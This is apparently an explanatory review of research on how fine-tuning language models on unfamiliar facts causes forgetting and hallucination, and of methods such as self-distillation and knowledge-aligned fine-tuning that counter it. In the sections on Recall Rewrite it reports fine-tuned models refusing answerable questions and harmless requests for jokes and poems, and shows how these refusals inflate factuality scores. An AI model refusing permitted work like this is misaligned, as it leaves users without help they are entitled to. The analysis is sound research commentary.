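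If fine-tuning is meant to teach a task, the model does not need to learn the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore trained some of the weights and left the rest unchanged (frozen).

| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned (%) | Known training questions correct (%) | Held-out known questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward layers, output weights only | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
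| Feed-forward layers, input weights only | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, with known questions only | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers kept held-out accuracy at 93.1%, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. The rows in between suggest that the amount of new knowledge matters more than which weights change. The table also makes the method look more dependable than it is. For two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Kaplan and colleagues report that training all the attention weights was not restrictive enough, so they had to train just one of the four types of attention weight.

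### Learning new facts while keeping the old

Sometimes the new facts are the reason for fine-tuning. For these cases Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises a model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. They first trained on the known questions for one epoch, so that the model learned the format, and saved a copy, $\theta_i$, as the "teacher". They then trained the model, $\theta$, on all 16,000 questions with the loss

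$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_i)$$

The first term is the ordinary one, which is low when the model gives the training answer a high probability. The second is

$$L_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{|M(y)|}\sum_{j\in M(y)} \text{KL}\Big(\text{softmax}(z_{\theta_i,j}/\tau)\,\big\|\,\text{softmax}(z_{\theta,j}/\tau)\Big)\right]$$

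where $M(y)$ is the set of positions in the training text and $z_{\theta,j}$ holds the model's raw scores for every possible word-piece at position $j$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply they favour the top candidates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if teacher and model give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Kaplan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\tau$ to 0.5.

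The two terms conflict on an unknown question because the teacher does not know the answer. The model can still learn it, but the penalty discourages unnecessary changes to the probabilities of the other candidates. With this loss, the model learned 93.4% of the new facts, almost as many as with ordinary fine-tuning. Its held-out accuracy ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak. On the two larger models, ordinary fine-tuning reduced held-out accuracy to 85–86%, while self-distillation kept it at about 95%.

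Kaplan and colleagues tried four methods that limit how far the weights move, but these worked much less well, leaving held-out accuracy at 80–83% at their best settings. The penalty on predictions was almost as effective when they applied it only to the teacher's 76 most probable word-pieces at each position, but useless when they chose 76 at random. This suggests that fine-tuning needs to preserve the model's ranking of plausible answers.

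They also tested both remedies on more ordinary training data, 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with model-written responses. They measured factual accuracy on 229 questions that the base model knew well. For 200 other instructions, a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared the fine-tuned model's response with a reference response. The second column gives the share of comparisons in which it preferred the fine-tuned model's response, counting each tie as half.

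| Version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Responses preferred (%) | Final factual accuracy (%) | Below the peak of 86.9% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8 | 82.0 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5 | 79.5 | 7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 | 1.7 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 | 0.9 |

Only the first of the three figures in the last column, the one for ordinary fine-tuning, is a drop, although Kaplan and colleagues describe all three that way. Ordinary fine-tuning peaked at 86.9% after its third epoch. The other two versions never reached that level, and both finished at their own highest accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning ended 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of only six questions.

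Stopping after the third epoch would have avoided the loss of factual accuracy. However, the responses were rated higher after the fourth epoch, when factual accuracy had fallen to 80.3%. A developer who looked only at response quality would have missed the drop in accuracy.

### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues consider three reasons why new facts might cause this damage.

- Behaviour: the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer.
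- Capacity: the model has limited room for facts, so new ones displace old ones.
- Interference: new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

The first and oldest explanation is that training a model on answers it does not know teaches it to answer without knowing. As The Decoder reported, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of training a model to name the Han Solo spin-off film when it has never learned that the film is called *Solo*. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation because training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of fact that were not in the training set, such as who founded a company.

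To compare the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise the same, and the answers were real countries. If the cause were a habit of answering without knowledge, both sets should do similar damage. If the cause were limited capacity, the damage should grow with the number of facts, whatever the places are called. If the cause were interference, the damage should occur mainly with the name-like places, because the model represents them more like real ones.

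The model learned all the invented facts, whether they were about name-like places or random identifiers. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out questions fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by 0–4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. The results changed little when Kaplan and colleagues replaced the answers, which were real countries, with invented names or random codes. Accuracy still fell by 38–41 points with a million name-like places and by about 4 with a million identifiers.

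They also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two word-pieces of each name-like place name with pieces of random identifiers. The similarity in the next table is the average cosine similarity, before fine-tuning, between the model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities. A value of 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| Places in the training set | Similarity to real cities | Points lost after 10,000 facts |
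|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the main cause. Naming one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, and each identifier contains another 32, so a million such facts amount to at most 40 million bits. By the usual estimate of at least 2 bits per parameter, a model of this size can hold about 3 billion bits. Even if it were full, the new facts would displace only about 1% of its contents.

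Capacity can still matter in other cases. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model with 6 million parameters on so much text that it had little capacity left. It could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. After much less pre-training, the same model could learn Spanish with almost no loss of English, provided that a penalty kept its predictions stable on text it had generated itself.

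### How similar facts interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model's factual knowledge as a single matrix of associations. Each subject $x$ has an internal representation $k_x$, its key, and each possible answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$. The matrix is the sum of all the stored pairs, and the score of an answer comes from multiplying the matrix by the key:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

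where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. A training step on a new subject $n$ with answer $a$ adds $\eta\,(u_a - \bar u)\,k_n^{\top}$ to $W$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\bar u$ is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ therefore changes by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_n, k_h\rangle$$

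The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, because the keys of Bergadena and Milan are similar. After enough such updates, "Greece" may overtake "Italy" for Milan. A random identifier produces just as strong an update, but it has little effect on Milan's scores because its key overlaps little with Milan's.

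The account correctly predicts the order of the rows in the table above, but its formula gives the wrong result when the measured similarities are used as the overlap. In the formula, the risk to an old fact grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it. A squared cosine cannot exceed 1, so the product is at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. For a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, it is at least 200,000. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative, and the similarity they measured is evidently not the overlap in the formula.

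Interference may also explain the spread of damage that Gekhman and colleagues attributed to behaviour. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models to answer reasoning questions about invented people. When the people in one task were unknown to the model, accuracy fell by 17–19% on tasks with similar wording and by 6–7% on tasks with different wording. Whether the tasks had the same meaning made little difference. Questions about who founded a company and where a place is are short and similar in form, so damage could spread between them in this way.

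Dang and colleagues believe that training on new facts weakens the model's attention to the name in the question, so that it relies too much on the surrounding words. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on facts about new people and found that its attention hardly changed, even though it quickly forgot the old ones. They also reproduced the main pattern in a network with no attention layers. Dang and colleagues reduced the damage by holding the output of the attention layers steady. Changes in attention may therefore contribute to forgetting in some models, but they are not necessary for it.

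### Whether the old facts are gone

A model that stops giving a correct answer may still have the fact in its weights. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found evidence for this after fine-tuning five Llama models on different numbers of questions. Models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. The largest difference, 13.69 points for Llama 3 8B, reflects both the number of examples and how well the model already knew the facts, because the 1,920 examples were facts it never got right and the 240 were facts it got right 25–50% of the time. When both sets consisted of facts the model never got right, training on the larger set resulted in a score 8.86 points lower.

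The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B from a follow-up experiment, so the differences vary slightly from the earlier ones. The score is the average accuracy over five groups of test questions, ranging from never known to well known. For the last column, Ye and colleagues took the 20% of weights that had changed most in the model trained on 1,920 examples and reset them to their values before fine-tuning.

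| How often the base model got the training facts right | Score after 240 examples (%) | Score after 1,920 examples (%) | Score after 1,920 examples, with 20% of weights reset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 |
| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 58.7 |

More data seriously hurt performance only when the facts were unfamiliar. Ye and colleagues state that 240 examples were best for every type of data, but in these runs training on the best-known facts gave a slightly higher score with 1,920. Resetting the weights recovered nearly all of the loss in the first row. It also improved accuracy on the training questions, so it did not work simply by removing the new facts. Much of the old knowledge must have survived in a form that the fine-tuned model could not use.

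Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a small model on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came from only part of the original range, such as half of the cities. Its recall of old facts with answers from the other half collapsed, partly returned as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the old facts again, so they must have survived the collapse.

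In their account, fine-tuning first pushes the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old facts without erasing what distinguishes them from one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common push no longer helps and training partly reverses it. Smaller changes to the representations of individual facts keep building up and do lasting damage.

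Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pre-trained on real text. Its recall of old facts recovered when the new facts randomly paired invented people with real companies and places, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues suggest that the common push remained useful for the product facts because the kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction had no effect.

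Some of the damage in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments was probably permanent. They found that the representations of old places had moved relative to one another, not just together, which, according to Palit and colleagues, causes permanent loss. Hidden and erased facts produce the same wrong answers for a user, but a developer may be able to recover hidden facts without retraining the model on them.

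### Questions the model never knew

Kaplan and colleagues argue that the results with random identifiers are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation. Both conditions trained the model to answer questions whose answers it could not have known, yet the training did much damage only when the places had name-like labels rather than random identifiers. But random identifiers look nothing like ordinary names, so a model could learn to make up answers for codes and still answer normally about cities.

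A more important limit is that the model knew the answers to all their test questions, so a habit of always answering would do no harm. The habit that Schulman described would show up mainly on questions whose answers the model never knew, where it should abstain. The identifier experiment therefore weakens the behavioural explanation for lost knowledge but does little to weaken the behavioural explanation for guessing.

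Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied guessing directly. They suggest that a model cannot easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The result is a "blind guess", the one distribution of answers that best fits all the unfamiliar examples together:

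$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the training answer to question $x_i$, and $L$ is the loss. The distribution $P$ does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this distribution whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On familiar test questions, the fine-tuned model favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

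They then fine-tuned the same base model on three versions of a set of TriviaQA questions:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen questions, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

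The comparison between the second and third versions shows that the model learned to abstain based on some signal of its own familiarity with a question, and not just how often to abstain. This is the ability that faithfulness to parametric knowledge requires, at least for questions that resemble the training set. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, the model tended to guess on unfamiliar questions if abstaining also lost 3, and to abstain if abstaining lost no points.

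The same change to the training answers can also protect what the model already knew. Gekhman and colleagues used the training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs, it answered 55.6% with the same accuracy. The accuracy of the model trained on the original answers had fallen by 4.2 points.

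However, the abstaining model answered fewer questions correctly at the early stopping point, about 36% of all test questions (multiplying the two percentages) compared with 43% for the model trained on the original answers. It gave far fewer wrong answers, about 22% instead of 57%, but it also declined some questions that the other model got right.

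## Fine-tuning only on what the model already knows

When a training answer is a single fact the model does not know, a developer can replace it with "I don't know". Longer answers usually mix known and unknown facts, so replacing the whole answer would discard the known ones. Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning removes the unknown facts and trains the model on the rest. If training on unknown facts teaches a model to go beyond its knowledge, removing them should make it more faithful to its parametric knowledge.

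Becker and colleagues define the method formally. For a prompt $P$ and a training response $R$, let $C(R \mid P)$ be the set of atomic claims that a model must know to give that response, leaving out anything the prompt already states. Let $K(M)$ be the set of claims that the base model $M$ knows. A response $R^*$ is knowledge-aligned if

$$C(R^* \mid P) \subseteq K(M)$$

Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning is any procedure that builds a training set of such responses and fine-tunes $M$ on it. The set $C$ includes knowledge that a response uses without stating. For example, a model has to know that a haiku has three lines to write one. As with faithfulness to parametric knowledge, whether a claim is true doesn't matter.

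### Four ways to build the training answers

The methods differ in how they estimate $K(M)$. The simplest has the base model write the answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) separate prompts that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. They keep the human answers to the prompts that don't call for facts. For each prompt that does, they show the base model five similar prompts with human answers, then sample ten answers from it. This assumes that a model writing from memory stays within its knowledge, but whenever the base model makes something up, the error goes into the training set.

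Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, start from the human answers instead and delete the claims the base model finds least probable. In their method, UNIT-cut, they take each word-piece $x$ of a claim and look up the model's most probable alternatives at that position. A second model judges whether each alternative would keep the meaning, contradict it or do neither. The certainty of the word-piece and the uncertainty of the whole claim $c$ are then

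$$\text{CCP}(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{same meaning}} P}{\sum_{\text{same meaning or contradicting}} P}, \qquad u(c) = 1 - \prod_{x \in c} \text{CCP}(x)$$

In the invented example of the lighthouse at Tarrow Point, suppose that after the words "The lighthouse opened in", the model gives the correct year, 1874, a probability of 30%, 1847 a probability of 45% and "spring" 25%. "Spring" does not contradict 1874, so it is left out of the calculation, and 1874 scores 0.30/(0.30 + 0.45) = 0.4. If all the other word-pieces score 1, the uncertainty of the claim is 0.6. Wu and colleagues remove the most uncertain quarter of the claims in the training set, and a language model rewrites the rest as fluent answers. The cut-off is arbitrary because it removes a quarter of the claims regardless of how much the model knows.

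Becker and colleagues add two methods. Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own answer, as FLAME does, but GPT-4o-mini checks each claim against Wikipedia and drops the unsupported ones. This check keeps lucky guesses along with real knowledge. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer, applies the recall test described earlier to each claim that requires stored knowledge, and has GPT-5-mini remove the claims that fail.

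In both methods, the rewriting model can return a refusal if too little of the answer is left. One prompt quoted a line from a song and asked for the song's title. The human answer correctly named "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model named U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, so Recall Rewrite replaced the training answer with a refusal. Recall Rewrite turned 302 of 3,467 answers into refusals.

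### Results for Qwen 3 4B

Becker and colleagues applied all four methods to the same prompts, which volunteers had written and answered for the OpenAssistant project. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen 3 4B on each resulting version with the same settings, then asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

The next table includes the number of unsupported claims, calculated from the paper's figures. After standard fine-tuning, the 5,061 supported claims were 36.0% of the claims that the evidence could settle, so there were about 14,060 such claims, about 9,000 of them unsupported.

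| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported (%) | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (standard fine-tuning) | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0 | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0 | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1 | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2 | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims. It removed about 7,000 false claims but also 2,500 true ones, half of the total. UNIT-cut removed nearly a third of the false claims and lost almost none of the true ones, without making the model refuse more often. A developer who cares about coverage might prefer UNIT-cut, even though its FActScore is much lower.

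The large difference in FActScore comes mainly from counting each refusal as fully supported. If a model refuses $r$ of $N$ prompts and has a FActScore of $F$, its average on the prompts it answers is

$$s = \frac{NF - r}{N - r}$$

This gives (170.5 − 4)/496, or about 34%, for standard fine-tuning and (382 − 252)/248, or about 52%, for Recall Rewrite. Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals contribute 50 of its 76 points. If refusals counted as zero, standard fine-tuning would score 33% and Recall Rewrite 26%.

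Even the rise from 34% to 52% overstates how much the biographies improved, because the two averages cover different people. Becker and colleagues also compared the two models person by person, which lets us separate the effect of refusing from the effect of writing better answers. The totals below are approximate.

| People | Standard: true claims | Standard: false claims | Recall Rewrite: true claims | Recall Rewrite: false claims |
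|---|---|---|---|---|
| 248 whom both models wrote about | 3,600 | 3,900 | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| 252 whom the Recall Rewrite model refused | 1,400 | 5,100 | 0 | 0 |

For the 248 people both models wrote about, the share of true claims rose from 49% to 56%. The rest of the 20-point gain came from refusals, which excluded people about whom the standard model was wrong nearly four times out of five.

The shared biographies also became shorter, from about 30 checked claims to 18. A model that writes less can leave out details it is less sure of, so some of the remaining gain may come from the shorter length. Still, the Recall Rewrite model made fewer false claims than the standard model for 215 of the 248 people and more for 22.

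Wu and colleagues had reported larger gains from UNIT-cut. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on long answers to questions from specialised fields such as finance and biomedicine. Removing the uncertain claims from those answers raised the truthfulness of the model's biographies from 50.2% to 70.5%, but GPT-4o judged them less informative when comparing them with a baseline model's. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the same change raised truthfulness from 49.6% to 54.4%. Across both models, several training mixtures and two tests, truthfulness rose in all 32 comparisons. Informativeness always fell for Llama but rose in 11 of 16 comparisons for Qwen.

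### Whether the refusals fall in the right places

On the biographies, the Recall Rewrite model seems to have refused mainly when it would otherwise have made things up. The standard model answered 248 of the 252 prompts that the Recall Rewrite model refused, and for 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. Asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, it described a Swedish singer who won a television contest. The standard model was mostly right about only one of the 252 people, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. This comparison infers the base model's knowledge from a fine-tuned model's answers, but the pattern is too strong for that to matter much.

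The second test, WildHalu, covers 500 subjects, including people, products and places. About half of them have no Wikipedia page. Models of this size know more about these subjects than about the people in the biography test.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (standard fine-tuning) | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 | 76.6 |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 2,900 | 73.0 |
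| UNIT-cut | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 | 81.2 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 1,900 | 80.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 | 84.2 |

Refusals explain less of the improvement here, because the average score on the prompts each model answered rose from 74% with standard fine-tuning to 82% with Recall Rewrite. But more of the refusals were mistakes. For 8 of the 55 refused subjects, at least 70% of the standard model's claims were true. All 21 of its claims about one of these subjects, the drug Lovenox, were correct.

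Becker and colleagues also used UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable questions and questions that have no answer because they rest on a false premise or mention something that does not exist. They report precision $p$, the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall $r$, the share of unanswerable questions refused. Because the two groups are the same size, the share of answerable questions refused is $r(1-p)/p$, which gives the last two columns below.

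| Kind of unanswerable question | Unanswerable refused: standard (%) | Unanswerable refused: Recall Rewrite (%) | Answerable refused: standard (%) | Answerable refused: Recall Rewrite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise (FalseQA) | 56.6 | 64.1 | 11.5 | 22.5 |
| Invented concept (NEC) | 43.9 | 66.3 | 11.7 | 26.6 |
| Noun replaced by an invented one (RefuNQ) | 50.7 | 79.1 | 24.2 | 47.3 |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse both answerable and unanswerable questions more often. On FalseQA, refusals rose more for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. On the other two sets, the model became somewhat better at telling the two apart, but most of the change was a general increase in refusals. Some of the extra refusals of answerable questions may still be justified, since a 4-billion-parameter model may not know the answer.

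Other refusals had nothing to do with knowledge. On an instruction-following test, the Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. It probably did so because the rewriting model had refused prompts such as "Tell me a funny joke!" in the training data. Seven of the 302 refusals replaced answers from which the recall test had removed no claims, and another 107 replaced answers that had lost at most a quarter of their knowledge claims. A better rewriting step could avoid many of these mistakes. The model's average over four tests of general ability, including coding and mathematics, fell only from 69.8% to 68.9%.

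The results were similar but weaker for a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 37.3% to 47.3%. However, refusals rose from 3 to 120, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. On WildHalu, the share of supported claims rose from 77.9% to 82.7%.

OLMo's developers have published their models from each stage of training, allowing a rough comparison with ordinary methods. After supervised fine-tuning, 30.7% of the claims in the official model's biographies were supported, and it refused 9 prompts. After preference training and reinforcement learning, 51.8% were supported, and it refused 229 prompts. This final model also made 4,860 supported claims, far more than the Recall Rewrite model, although the Recall Rewrite model did better on WildHalu. Alibaba's official Qwen 3 Instruct refused almost as many biographies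 as the Recall Rewrite model but made 6,100 supported claims. The official models had much more training data, so this is not a fair comparison of methods, but it shows that frequent refusal need not halve the number of supported claims.

### Changing only the share of known claims

The four training sets differ in length, style and number of refusals, as well as in how much of their content the base model knows. Becker and colleagues therefore built three further sets for Qwen 3 4B with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Of the claims that required stored knowledge, they kept only known ones in the first set, equal numbers of known and unknown ones in the second, and only unknown ones in the third. The table gives results for biographies. Its last column uses the formula above to exclude refusals from FActScore.

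| Known claims in training answers (%) | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported (%) | FActScore on answered prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 | 47 |
| 50 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 | 37 |
| 0 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 | 38 |

Becker and colleagues conclude that a higher share of known claims makes a model more factual, but the effect looks more like a threshold. Raising the known share from zero to half barely changed the share of supported claims. The pattern is the same on WildHalu, where the figures were 79.0%, 78.7% and 84.7% for known shares of 0%, 50% and 100%. If each unknown claim did a fixed amount of harm, the middle set would have scored about halfway between the other two. The experiment had no set between 50% and 100%, so it cannot show where the change happens or how sharp it is.

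Refusals also jumped, even though all three training sets contained the same number of refusal examples. A likely explanation is that the model can learn to answer what is familiar and refuse what is not when every answer in its training set uses known facts. If half the facts are unknown, the set also contains many examples of answering without knowing, so the refusals no longer clearly show where the model's knowledge ends. On UnknownBench, the models trained on unknown claims also refused less selectively than the one trained only on known claims.

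The sets still differed in answer length, because the human answers contained fewer unknown claims. Answers averaged 16.5 claims in the fully known set, 13.8 in the mixed one and 12.6 in the unknown one. This difference probably does not explain the result, since training on longer answers would then have made the model write fewer claims and refuse more often.

The number of refusal examples matters too. When Becker and colleagues kept the usual recall test but allowed only 100 refusals in training, the model refused to write 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. UNIT-cut had a slightly higher share, 45.1%, and made far more supported claims. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage over UNIT-cut on biographies therefore comes from its refusals. The choice of facts also matters, since with the same 100 refusals, the stricter recall test described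 earlier raised the share to 49.8%.

### Why FLAME helped in 2024 but not here

FLAME did not improve on standard fine-tuning in either of Becker and colleagues' tests, although Lin and colleagues had reported a clear benefit. Lin and colleagues used a much larger model, Llama 2 70B, and 3,200 prompts, also from OpenAssistant. After fine-tuning on human answers, the model's biographies contained an average of 21.1 correct facts and 26.8 errors. After fine-tuning on FLAME's answers, they contained 19.9 correct facts (about 6% fewer) and 19.5 errors (about 27% fewer), and the FActScore rose from 44.7% to 49.5%.

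The 5.6-point improvement that Lin and colleagues emphasise is between models that had also gone through preference training, a later stage in which FLAME adds pairs of more and less accurate answers. The benefit of changing only the supervised stage varied with the test. The score rose from 38.6% to 41.4% on a second set of factual prompts but hardly changed on a third (54.4% to 54.2%).

Even on biographies, FLAME's fine-tuning stage did not make the model more factual than the base model. The base model scored 53.1% when Lin and colleagues gave it example biographies to imitate. Fine-tuning on human answers lowered this score by 8.4 points, and FLAME's fine-tuning lowered it by a little under half as much.

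Model size may explain the different results. A small base model makes more mistakes when it writes its own training answers, and FLAME has no step that removes them. In a pilot experiment that fits this explanation, Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B either on biographies it wrote on its own or on biographies it wrote with the help of retrieved documents. The biographies written with retrieval were much more accurate, with a FActScore of 55.4% compared with 39.1%, but training on them produced a slightly worse model, at 35.7% compared with 37.9%. Neither trained model improved on the base model.

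*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also found no benefit from FLAME with a small model. In biographies by Llama 3 8B, 30.3% of the claims were correct with FLAME and 32.7% with standard fine-tuning. Evidence Rewrite's results give some support to the idea that errors are the problem. It differs from FLAME mainly in removing unsupported claims, and it did better in both of Becker and colleagues' tests. But neither study varied model size while keeping everything else the same.

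### Training on what the model judges to be true

Checking a model's own answers against documents removes false claims but may keep true claims that the model only guessed. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares this kind of filter with one that relies on the model's internal activations. The experiments used three models of about 7 billion parameters each, already tuned to follow instructions, and covered biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms.

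The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model's own answers, ten for each subject. An external filter kept the claims that followed from the Wikipedia text. An internal filter used a probe to predict which claims were true. The researchers kept the same number of claims for each subject under every method, so that shorter training answers could not explain the result. They also tried a random filter, which kept that number of claims whether or not they were true. The table shows the percentage of claims that were correct in the biographies the models wrote after training.

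| Training data | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Own answers, random filter | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Own answers, external filter | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Own answers, internal filter | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

In every case, training on the models' own filtered answers worked better than training on Wikipedia, although Wikipedia is more accurate. The internal filter also did better than the external one for all three models and all three subjects, by 0.1 to 7.9 points, even though the data it selected contained more false claims. Training on claims that fit the model's knowledge can therefore do more to reduce hallucination than training on more accurate claims.

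The random filter accounts for a good part of the gain, especially for Mistral. Training on short answers made the model write short answers, and it also began to refuse 28.5% of prompts. With the internal filter, Mistral's answers shrank from about 63 claims to 10.5. Multiplying by the share of correct claims gives roughly 19 correct claims per answer before training and 8 afterwards, a loss of detail as large as the one Becker and colleagues found. Comparing the internal filter with the random filter is fairer because both produced answers of similar length, and the internal filter still scored 19 to 24 points higher.

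The advantage of the internal filter over the external one is harder to interpret. The researchers describe the probe as measuring what a model believes, but they trained it on claims about a separate set of subjects that the external filter had labelled true or false, so it may have partly learned what true claims usually look like. When they examined about 100 claims on which the two filters disagreed, those that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed. A model trained on vaguer claims will make fewer errors even if the filter has no special access to what the model knows.

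The gains mostly carried over to other subjects. After Mistral was trained on plots with the internal filter, its biographies were 68.6% correct, up from 29.6% originally, although it refused 44.5% of the prompts. The exception was Llama 2, which got worse at describing plots after training on medical terms, scoring 46.4% with the internal filter and 38.2% with the external one, down from 47.4% originally. The transfer was between closely related tasks, since every prompt asked for a description from memory, without a supplied passage.

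### Teaching the facts before the task

Filtering makes the training answers fit what the model knows, but it discards text. Other methods keep the text. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) label passages that carry a factual risk and penalise the model for becoming too confident in them. They report better factual scores than standard fine-tuning, but their question-answering tests gave the model five retrieved passages with each question, so the results are little evidence of whether the model stays faithful to the knowledge stored in its weights.

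Liu and colleagues change the model to fit the answers. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the base model, training has two steps:

$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{know}}} L(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}};\, D_{\text{know}})$$

$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} L(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\, D_{\text{task}})$$

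Liu and colleagues first train the knowledge adapter $\Delta_{\text{know}}$ on $D_{\text{know}}$, which contains many paraphrased statements of the facts in the training answers. They then freeze it and train the skill adapter $\Delta_{\text{skill}}$ on the task itself, such as writing biographies. The model has already learned the facts it has to use, so the training answers are knowledge-aligned without any deletions. Finally, they remove the knowledge adapter and use the model with weights $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$. They hope the skill adapter has learned to write from whatever knowledge the model has, and will now draw on what the model learned in pre-training.

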